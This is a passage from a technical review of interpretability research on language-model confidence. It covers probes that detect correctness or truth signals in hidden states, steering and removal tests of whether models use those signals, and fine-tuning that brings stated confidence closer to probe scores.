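The rating can also go wrong after the model has retrieved its judgment. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 99, then replaced wrong answers in the conversation with correct ones. In some cases the models gave the correct answer a much lower rating than they had given their own wrong one. Zhao and colleagues used these cases to trace which parts of the network raised the rating.

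They found a small set of feed-forward blocks and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, acting at the last token of the prompt. In each model, 3,000 of more than half a million connections were enough to reproduce most of the preference for high numbers, and cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of it. Largely the same components appeared for different sets of questions, so the inflation doesn't seem to depend on the kind of question.

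Averaging out the ten most important components reduced Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A lower ECE alone doesn't mean that the new ratings rank answers better. The study did not examine the post-answer token, so it is unclear how much useful judgment the inflated ratings hide in these small models. There may be little, since Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and signals from probes or repeated answers in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

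### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

The conclusion of *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) seems to conflict with the idea of a stored judgment. Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mostly in versions without instruction training. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and another asked it to rate, without attempting the problem, how likely it was to solve it. They trained one probe to predict the share of 50 attempts that the model got right and another to predict its stated confidence, both at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's score correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate.

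They then compared the two probes' weights using the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Qwen2.5 7B it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model holds an accurate estimate of its own ability and fails to use it when it states its confidence.

Probe directions that are far apart can still rank examples in nearly the same order, as on the logic task of Villuri and colleagues. If two numbers in a hidden state correlate at 0.9, and one probe reads only the first while another reads only the second, the probes' weights are at right angles but their scores still correlate at 0.9. In the error-detection study, a probe trained to predict Gemma's verdicts on whether one sentence follows from another also predicted its verdicts on trivia, with an AUROC of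 0.934, although its cosine with the probe trained on trivia was only 0.13.

Miao and Ungar ran stronger checks, however. Cho and colleagues found that correctness takes up between two and eight dimensions, so comparing a single direction for each signal could miss some overlap. Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each signal. They tried to predict each signal from the other's directions, which would have exposed the overlap in the two-number example, and explained at most 5.6% of the variance. The two signals therefore share little in this setting.

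The relation between the accuracy and confidence directions also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions from differences between group averages instead of probe weights, the cosine between them reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate itself, but fell as low as −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden state before the model had written either the rating or the solution. The change must therefore come from the prompt's instructions or the model's preparation for a longer reply, not from reasoning it had already written.

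Miao and Ungar also changed the model's confidence rating without retraining. They built a steering direction from prompts that told the model to be very cautious or to trust itself. Adding or subtracting this direction shifted Llama's average confidence on maths problems from 45% to as high as 86% or as low as 18%. When they set the steering strength for each question so that the rating matched the accuracy probe's estimate, Llama's ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points. This result shows that the information is in the hidden state, but because the estimate came from a separate probe, it doesn't show that the model could report it without help.

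### How both findings could hold

The two findings may be compatible because they concern different times. Miao and Ungar read the hidden state before an answer exists. Kumaran and colleagues find that the judgment that shapes the rating comes after the answer, and their interventions before the answer had no effect. The model could represent its estimate of future success and its judgment of a finished answer along different directions. In the error-detection study, a probe for Gemma's verdict and one for how reliably Gemma can recall the fact were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.007). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found, in a multiple-choice task, that Gemma's hidden state just before the answer held largely separate information about its stated confidence and its token probabilities.

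The stored judgment may also mostly reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer, rather than whether the answer is true. The rating could then match the judgment and still be a poor guide to accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found evidence for this in Gemma. At the post-answer token, the later decision to give or withhold the answer and the answer's correctness lay in roughly perpendicular directions, and the decision influenced the hidden state more strongly. That separation appears after the answer, so timing can't explain it.

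A probe trained on correctness can also pick up a model's commitment to its answer. In *Not One Belief*, the score of a probe trained on Qwen2.5 7B's first answers rose on 79 of 80 questions when the model repeated a wrong answer after being asked again. The pattern did not hold for new questions on four of the other models.

An experiment on one model could show whether timing or commitment explains the disagreement. Qwen2.5 7B would suit it because both groups have studied that model. Researchers would train accuracy and confidence probes on the same questions, before and after the answer, and measure how much information the two probes share at each point. They would then steer the post-answer hidden state along the correctness direction, after removing any part that overlaps with stated confidence, and check whether the rating changes. Existing steering experiments can't settle this because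 they build their directions from high and low ratings. If the two probes share much more information after the answer, timing explains most of the disagreement. If they still share little and the rating does not change, the rating depends on something other than the correctness signal the probe detects.

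## Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe only reads hidden states, so researchers intervene to test whether the model uses the signal a probe finds. They remove the signal, or increase or decrease it, then let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

Both tests can mislead. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, where a is truth plus plausibility and b is plausibility alone. Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and plausibility is the same on average for true and false statements. Then a − b equals truth, so the best probe has weights of +1 on a and −1 on b and never makes a mistake.

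If later layers read only b, the model never uses truth, even though it is perfectly decodable. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's weights still lowers b and changes the output, so a successful steering test would wrongly suggest that the model uses truth. If later layers read a + b instead, truth does affect the output, but steering fails because the same push raises a by as much as it lowers b, leaving the sum unchanged. Steering would work if the push changed only a, since true and false statements differ on average only in a.

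### Removing the signal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a removal test for language models. They train a linear classifier to detect a property, delete the direction it reads, and repeat with a new classifier until none does better than guessing. For a direction d of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h · d) d

*Amnesic Probing* assumes that the more a model's behaviour changes without a property, the more useful that property is to the model. In tests on BERT, which fills in missing words, how well a probe detected a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to BERT's word predictions.

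Removal can be incomplete or destroy too much. In the example above, one deletion turns both a and b into plausibility plus half of truth, so a weaker probe still works. A second deletion removes truth completely, but it also removes plausibility, so any change in behaviour could come from either loss.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses a truth direction by removing it. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual true–false questions incorrectly, then deleted a published truth direction at one layer. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and deleting it flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. The model therefore depends on something along that direction, but the flip rate doesn't measure how much. An answer flips only if the True–False margin crosses zero, and other layers or tokens may carry copies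 of the signal.

They then asked which parts of the direction matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, and removed 16 of its 16,384 features at a time.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest estimated effect on the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
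| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's weights moved the probe's score more than the features that ranked high on both lists, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. A probe can therefore give large weights to features that the model barely uses. The set that did best was chosen by how active each feature was as well as by its direction.

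It is less certain that the effective features represent truth. In one run on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped 86 answers from True to False and 4 the other way. The model had answered True to 710 of the statements before the removal, so this may have weakened a general preference for True.

### Why a failed steering test is weak evidence

Researchers often take a steering direction from a probe's weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether that is a good choice in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a series of directions

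w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the average hidden state of true answers minus that of false ones, Σ describes how hidden states spread within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ makes the direction almost equal to Δμ. A smaller λ adjusts for the spread, as the best probe in the two-number example does when it subtracts plausibility. To compare pushes fairly, they matched how much each one changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

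The best probe and the best steering direction differed in all three models, both for truthfulness and for whether a review was positive. Probes were most accurate, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was between about one and a few times the average spread per dimension. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that spread, which gives a direction closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For reviews, it steered about as well as Δμ. Li and colleagues had found the same disadvantage for probe weights when steering LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers. A weak result from steering along a probe's weights may therefore mean only that those weights are a poor direction for steering.

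A medical study shows other ways steering can fail. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times, with written reasoning. Liu called an error "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe at the end of the answer distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, slightly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the more common type.

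Liu tried 29 ways of adding a fixed direction to the hidden states on 1,273 new questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The steering code worked, since it changed how often the model refused requests. Steering also changed 38% to 56% of the medical answers in the runs Liu examined in full, but the changes did about as much harm as good, or more. Steering along a direction common to all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

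There are several reasons why these failures do not show that the model ignores the signal:

- At the end of the question, before the model began to write, the probe was right only 54.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The signal develops during the answer, and a push that is the same from the start cannot respond to it.
- About 88% of the overthinking direction coincided with the general direction between right and wrong answers, so a push along it probably disturbed other computation.
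- Each test on its own had only about a 20% chance of detecting a modest real effect, although 29 null results together are more convincing.
- A signal that an answer is wrong doesn't contain the right answer. A model could use it to decline a question even if steering never made it more accurate.

A small neural network that computed a separate change for each hidden state raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model evidently relies on something along that direction, but it could be the medical reasoning itself rather than a signal of failure. Removing the direction with an adjustment for the spread within groups had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

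### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The best evidence that models use what probes find concerns confidence rather than truth. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 80B and DeepSeek 671B 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options. It recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy, and asked the model in a separate prompt to rate its answer in words. It then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

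GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and was 69.1% accurate on the rest, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its probability from the first round was the best predictor of abstaining, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or content. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

The researchers could steer only Gemma. To find a steering direction, they used 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They took its average hidden state on the 25 where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average on the 25 where the preference was weak. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

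This causal effect is large but hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the direction. They defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction already contained a tendency to abstain. They also attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to answering. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to explain.

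The stated ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did, but they predicted abstaining in all four models even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The probabilities also predicted abstaining after the researchers accounted for the ratings, and the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. The stated ratings therefore leave out something that influences the decision to abstain, which is what "used but not reported" means. The output probabilities already reveal the missing part, so detecting it does not require a probe.

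These results don't show that the models use a hidden record of whether they are right. In Gemma, a correctness probe at the last token before the answer did not improve predictions of abstention beyond the two confidence measures. After accounting for those measures, the probe's remaining signal predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit when they steered their three models toward "unknown" on questions about less famous people and things. They sampled five extra answers per question and called an error uncertain if it recurred at most twice and confident if it recurred at least four times. The table shows the rise in abstentions in percentage points.

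| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Steering along the "unknown" direction made the models abstain on questions where their answers already varied, but it hardly affected the errors they kept repeating. The direction came largely from questions on which the models had already abstained, so it may capture the tendency to abstain more than a lack of knowledge. When a correct answer had appeared among the samples, steering rarely recovered it, and steering in a random direction did so about as often.

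### Copying the probe's answer into the model's choice

Steering adds the same direction to every question. Park and colleagues instead computed a separate change for each question, using their probes for the correct option (the knowledge probe) and for the option the model will choose (the prediction probe). Their edit makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the knowledge probe's scores:

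h′ = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred)

where W holds the prediction probe's weights, with one column per option, and s_know and s_pred are the two lists of scores. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA with four options when they edited six layers. "Fixed steering" adds the same average difference to every question.

| Model | Unedited | Fixed steering | Edited | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
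| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 60.1% | 61.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 73.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

The edit closed most of the gap between the model and the probe in Llama, but only about a quarter of it in Qwen2.5. On multiple-choice versions of reasoning tasks, where the probe led the model by 2.5 to 5.5 points, the best version of the edit closed much of the gap.

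The gains show that the directions the prediction probe reads help control the model's choice. They don't show that the model uses the knowledge probe's signal, because the researchers supplied the connection between that signal and the choice. An edit that copied answers from an answer key could work just as well. To test whether the unedited model uses the signal, researchers would have to remove it and see whether accuracy falls.

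If the edit helped the model apply general knowledge that it had failed to use, it should also help on other tasks. Probes trained on one benchmark mostly didn't help on another, and the exceptions were between benchmarks that call for similar skills. When Qwen2.5 answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, the edit raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

### Detecting an error without avoiding it

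The claim that models know but do not say often rests on results like those of the corrupted-arithmetic study by Goel and colleagues. They generated 500 arithmetic word problems with two to four steps and exact answers. For each problem they made a clean conversation and one to three corrupted ones, in which an earlier reply by the model contained a wrong value. They used five types of error, such as adding one to the result, using the wrong operator or multiplying by ten, and carried each wrong value through the later steps. The probe had to tell clean from corrupted conversations. Because each problem appeared in both versions, its difficulty could not reveal the label.

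Two controls support the probe's near-perfect detection. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the training–test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When the researchers trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and error type. The probe therefore detects something more general than the signs of one type of error.

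When the models had to state their confidence, their scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the answers they scored highest were wrong about as often as those they scored lowest. When not asked, none of the four models running without extended reasoning expressed doubt in any of its 258 conversations. The models' stated confidence did not reflect the error signal.

It is harder to tell whether the models use the signal. The probe's score did not predict which corrupted conversations would end in a wrong answer, but this test may have been unable to show a link. The probe detects whether the context contains an error, and all of these conversations contained one. There were also few failures to predict, because a failure counted only if the model had solved the clean version, and the models solved 23% to 31% of those.

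Goel and colleagues also used the probe as an alarm, with three possible responses when it fired. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 3B on 65 corrupted conversations.

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck its work | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step and replace it | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one the probe scores as least error-like | 4 | 1 |

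On Llama 3.1 8B, choosing among sampled steps corrected four answers and made no correct answer wrong. These numbers are too small to rank the methods confidently. Replacing the previous step cut the share of conversations that triggered the alarm from nearly all to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this to suggest that the signal need not be the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But replacing a step changes the text as well as the signal, and models that fail most clean problems will often fail for other reasons. The researchers claim only that the signal is decodable, and leave direct changes to the hidden states for later work.

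### Which cases support which explanation

None of these studies shows that a model never uses a truth signal. To show that, a study would have to remove the signal at every layer and token where a probe can find it, and see no change in any behaviour that might depend on it. The closest cases are the hidden random process in OLMo-2-1B and the properties that BERT did not need for predicting words, and neither concerns truth.

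The abstention study supports the view that a model can use a signal without reporting it, though the signal in that study is confidence rather than correctness. Gemma also uses the judgment it stores after an answer. Changing that judgment changes the stated rating, so the signal is at least partly reported. The truth direction in Gemma 2 9B has a partial effect on the model's verdicts, but this may come from a preference for answering True.

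The multiple-choice results are consistent with a model that leaves much of the probe's signal unused when choosing an answer, at least on TruthfulQA, though the signal could still affect something else. The medical and arithmetic studies don't settle whether the model uses the signal, because Liu's interventions changed many answers without isolating the failure signal, and Goel and colleagues never changed the error signal on its own.

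## Can a model be trained to report what the probe reads?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to a probe's score, at least on factual questions and in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In a September 2026 study, Xi and colleagues cut the average calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-14B from 0.542 to 0.113 on three question sets absent from its training. It is less clear whether the training taught the model to report a signal its hidden states already contained or built a new classifier inside the model, just as fitting a probe builds one outside.

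### Early attempts

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues warned that models trained to predict their own success might only be learning which questions are hard for anyone. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence in models that do not reason before answering. Probes on the unchanged models generalised poorly, so Kapoor and colleagues trained a separate model to judge correctness.

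*Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* describes an early attempt to change what the model itself writes, which a separate judge doesn't do. The researchers used held-out questions to convert a model's first estimates of its uncertainty into meaningful probabilities, then fine-tuned a smaller model on examples that stated those probabilities. They called their experiments preliminary.

### A failed attempt and its repair

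*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) tried a similar approach on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The researcher turned the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and trained the model to write its most common answer followed by that target. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

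His preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn to write wrong answers. But Gemma had answered most questions either always correctly or always wrongly, so nearly all the remaining questions had a target of 95%, and the model learned to write 95%. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the plan called for stopping there.

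The researcher then put back the 893 questions he had removed and trained again. On 1,000 held-out questions the AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The trained model wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time. Of the answers it rated 95%, 77% were correct, compared with 22% of those it rated 5%.

Before training, a probe at the last token of the answer reached 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 in the middle of the network, so the model's stated confidence after training came close to the probe's scores. The comparison isn't exact, because training also changed the answers, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

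The model learned from the same kind of labels that a probe does, because its training target counts correct answers, which requires an answer key. The study calls this target self-consistency, even though that name suggests something a model could work out without help. The answer key also explains why the ten-answer score itself had an AUROC of 0.999.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to explain by training on trivia and confidence numbers. The models wrote their answers in different formats, and the researcher used a different parser for each. The control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions, too few to show whether the gain is real.

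### Training toward the probe's score

Xi and colleagues trained a model on a probe's confidence scores. First, a reasoning model answered each trivia question 20 times, and the probe scored every attempt from the hidden state just before the final answer. The researchers then replaced each confidence number in the model's text with the probe's score, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged. A second model discarded texts whose tone no longer matched the number. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the base model of the same family on 10,000 of the edited texts.

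In one example, the question was which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen3-14B answered York with a confidence of 85, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York a score of 0.665, so the confidence in the edited text is 66.

The table compares the result for Qwen3-14B with several alternatives. One rescales the original stated confidence with a curve fitted on trivia. Two others use the same training procedure, but one takes its targets from the share of the 20 attempts that were correct and the other from how often the model repeated the same answer. ConfTuner, an earlier method, uses no probe and trains the final number directly on whether the answer was right. The new question sets are three other collections of factual questions.

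| Source of the stated confidence | AUROC, trivia | ECE, trivia | AUROC, new sets | ECE, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.825 | 0.178 | 0.715 | 0.542 |
| Original model, rescaled | 0.825 | 0.013 | 0.714 | 0.274 |
| Trained on share correct | 0.878 | 0.093 | 0.747 | 0.227 |
| Trained on repeated answers | 0.876 | 0.063 | 0.753 | 0.236 |
| ConfTuner | 0.913 | 0.048 | 0.815 | 0.125 |
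| Trained on the probe's score | 0.928 | 0.024 | 0.783 | 0.113 |
| Trained on the probe's average score per question | 0.930 | 0.012 | 0.785 | 0.099 |

Rescaling worked on trivia but not on the new sets, much as a refitted cut-off can fail on a new prompt. Training on the probe's score improved both ranking and calibration. The improvement came more from the new numbers than from the fine-tuning itself, since a model trained on texts with the original confidence numbers still had an ECE of 0.522 on the new sets. The model trained on the probe's score was still less well calibrated than the probe, which had an average ECE of 0.056 on those sets.

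ConfTuner, which uses no probe, ranked answers best on the new sets, so a model can learn a useful confidence without being trained on a probe's scores. However, its confidences were sometimes inconsistent. In about a fifth of responses, the model also mentioned a confidence while reasoning, and in 28% of those the final number differed from it by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on the probe's scores.

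One result favours the view that training taps something already in the model. The share of correct attempts estimates how often the model gets a question right more accurately than the probe's score does, yet it made a worse training target. Xi and colleagues mixed the two targets to find out why. Labels with the probe's range of values but the ranking from the share of correct attempts left the ECE on new sets at about 0.23. Labels with the probe's ranking but values from the share of correct attempts lowered it to 0.145.

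Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's ranking is easier to learn because it depends only on the model's hidden state, which the trained model can compute from the question. The share of correct attempts also reflects differences in accuracy that the hidden state does not encode, which the model could only memorise. Sampling noise does not explain the gap, because 92% of the gain in Brier score on the new sets came from questions the model almost never got right, where that noise is small. But any target that follows simply from the text would also be easy to learn, whether or not the model already represented correctness.

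The method also worked on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test than the MMLU questions used for training, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.697 to 0.843. But when the model chose the same wrong answer in all four orderings of the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67, and the trained model, having learned from the probe, also stayed confident.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know*, written earlier in 2026 by the same researcher as the Gemma study, also trains models toward a probe's score, using LoRA. In seven of the eight models it covers, the probe's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, while the models' average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%.

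### Better predictions without better reports

Some methods with similar names improve a predictor outside the model without changing the model's stated confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters how confident they were before and after answering questions on facts, logic and mathematics. Stated confidence was usually somewhat better after the answer. Even then, the best probe on the hidden states had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, by 0.10 on facts, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics.

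Kale trained a probe on hidden states from after the answer, where the signal is better. He then fitted a regression that predicts this probe's scores from hidden states before the answer, so that the model would not have to answer first. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Probe before the answer | Regression before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
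| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The regression transferred to other question sets in the same subject but not reliably to other subjects. Kale also reports that it beats an ordinary probe with as few as 25 training examples. That comparison is uneven because the regression's targets came from a probe trained on the full training set.

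Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, used an internal estimate as feedback during training. Their estimator is a full copy of a language model with one added output, fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is correct. They then trained the answering model by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = format + z − (s − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the estimator's score. The last term is largest when the estimator judges the answer accurately, so the model learns to write reasoning that makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. It never states a confidence.

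On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the estimator had an AUROC of 0.757 for Qwen3-8B's answers. The confidence that a model stated after reinforcement learning on calibration had an AUROC of only 0.596. Training the model on the estimator's feedback and updating the estimator in turn raised the estimator's AUROC to 0.800.

Several earlier studies had found that trained verbal confidence beat separate estimators. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to training the estimators for too long. Extended training worsened their own estimator's Brier score on new question sets from 0.184 to 0.258.

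Their result shows that reinforcement learning on stated confidence left much of the available ranking ability unused. It does not show that the answering model had a hidden judgment of whether its answers were correct. The estimator is as large as that model and was trained on labelled answers, so it may have learned to check answers itself.

### Reports about changes inside the model

Correctness is a poor subject for testing whether a model can report its internal states, because researchers can't set it directly. They can, however, change a hidden state and ask the model about the change. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the layer 16 hidden states of eight open models that had not been trained to report such changes and had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara asked each model whether its computation had changed and compared its replies with those from unaltered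 runs.

None of the eight could reliably tell the difference. In the largest test, 11,216 pairs of runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007. Yet a probe at the same layer detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes several layers later made no errors on 48 held-out items. Qwen always replied that nothing had changed, but it was less confident in that reply after a real change, and its confidence distinguished changed from unchanged runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

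Ferrara then fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA on 400 examples of altered hidden states and 400 unaltered ones. The model reported all 100 new alterations in a test and gave no false alarms in 100 unaltered runs. He used this model to check that his method could detect an accurate report. The alterations had the same form and location as in training, so the model may have learned to detect one conspicuous kind of disturbance.

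Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested whether such training carries over to another task. They avoided yes–no questions because altering the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B made it favour "Yes" just as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Their model had to pick which of ten sentences they had altered. Training raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over the layers and strengths of the alteration, compared with 10% for guessing.

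The same model also improved on a task it had not trained on, choosing which of two sentences had received the stronger change. Its average accuracy rose only from 30.2% to 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%, but its accuracy at the best combination of layer and strength rose from 49.9% to 100%. Hahami and colleagues count the improvement as generalisation, and the result at the best combination is the stronger evidence for this. Their larger Llama models already reached 100% at their best settings before training.

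Some models learn to report such changes without special training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3 32B through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They altered one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

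That looks like a model gradually learning to report a signal it already had. But the gap between the model's answers and the probe depended on where the researchers made the change. When they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model answered only 37.7% correctly after training, while the probe scored 83.1%. A probe already scored 37.2% before any training, so the architecture alone passes some of this information along. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers rely on the same features as the probe.

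### A path to an old signal or a new classifier?

Training may connect a model's report to a signal already in the model, so that the report depends on that signal. It may instead teach the model a new classifier, which could use any cue that predicts correctness, including cues anyone can see in the question. Several tests can help distinguish these possibilities, but researchers have run some much more extensively than others.

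The most common test is transfer to new domains. The models Xi and colleagues trained did well on new factual question sets, and the Gemma model improved slightly on MMLU. Transfer rules out memorisation of the training questions, but it can't separate the two explanations, because a new classifier for difficulty would also transfer wherever the same questions look hard. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, since probes on unchanged models often fail in new domains too.

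Xi and colleagues checked whether four visible cues could explain the trained model's performance. A classifier given the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the original stated confidence and the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.858 on trivia. On the new sets its AUROC fell to 0.697, below that of the original stated confidence alone, while the trained model reached 0.783. The trained model had therefore learned more than these four cues.

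One test is to train model B to predict when model A is right, using only the questions and A's answers. If B does as well as A does after the same training, A doesn't need access to its own hidden states to make its report. None of the training studies above includes this test among its main results. The closest comparison is with probes on another model's states, which did almost as well as probes on a model's own.

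Xi and colleagues unintentionally ran a similar test. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on scores from a probe of the reasoning version. When they trained the reasoning version instead, the AUROC on new sets was almost the same, at 0.774 against 0.783, so the scores may contain little that is specific to one version. The two versions share their pretraining, though, so a model from another family would give a harder test.

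Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to report a simpler signal than the one a truth probe reads: the activation of a single neuron while the model read a text. On new text, the reports closely matched the real values. To check what the reports depended on, the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one and asked again. For neurons in the later layers, read at tokens well before the question, the reports no longer followed the value. In these cases, the model had been inferring the activation from other cues, a shortcut that Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

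They then turned on the weights added by training only for the question, not while the model read the text. This kept the neuron's signal exactly as it was before training. Reports on ordinary text stayed about as accurate, but none followed a replaced value, even in the early layers. Training had therefore not given the model a way to read the unchanged signal. Where reports did follow a replaced value, training had also changed how the model processed the text.

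Adding replaced values to the training examples fixed much of the problem and also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the improvement did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. Tang and colleagues concede that one could call their trained model "simply a 'probe'". They did not run the second-model test because an outside model has no corresponding neuron to change.

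The equivalent check for confidence would be to change the correctness signal in the trained model and see whether its stated confidence changes accordingly. Held-out accuracy can't replace this check, as the accurate reports that Tang and colleagues first obtained show. It would be better to change the signal along the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers than along the probe's weights, which often steer poorly. None of the studies that trained models to state their confidence in an answer reports this check among its main results.
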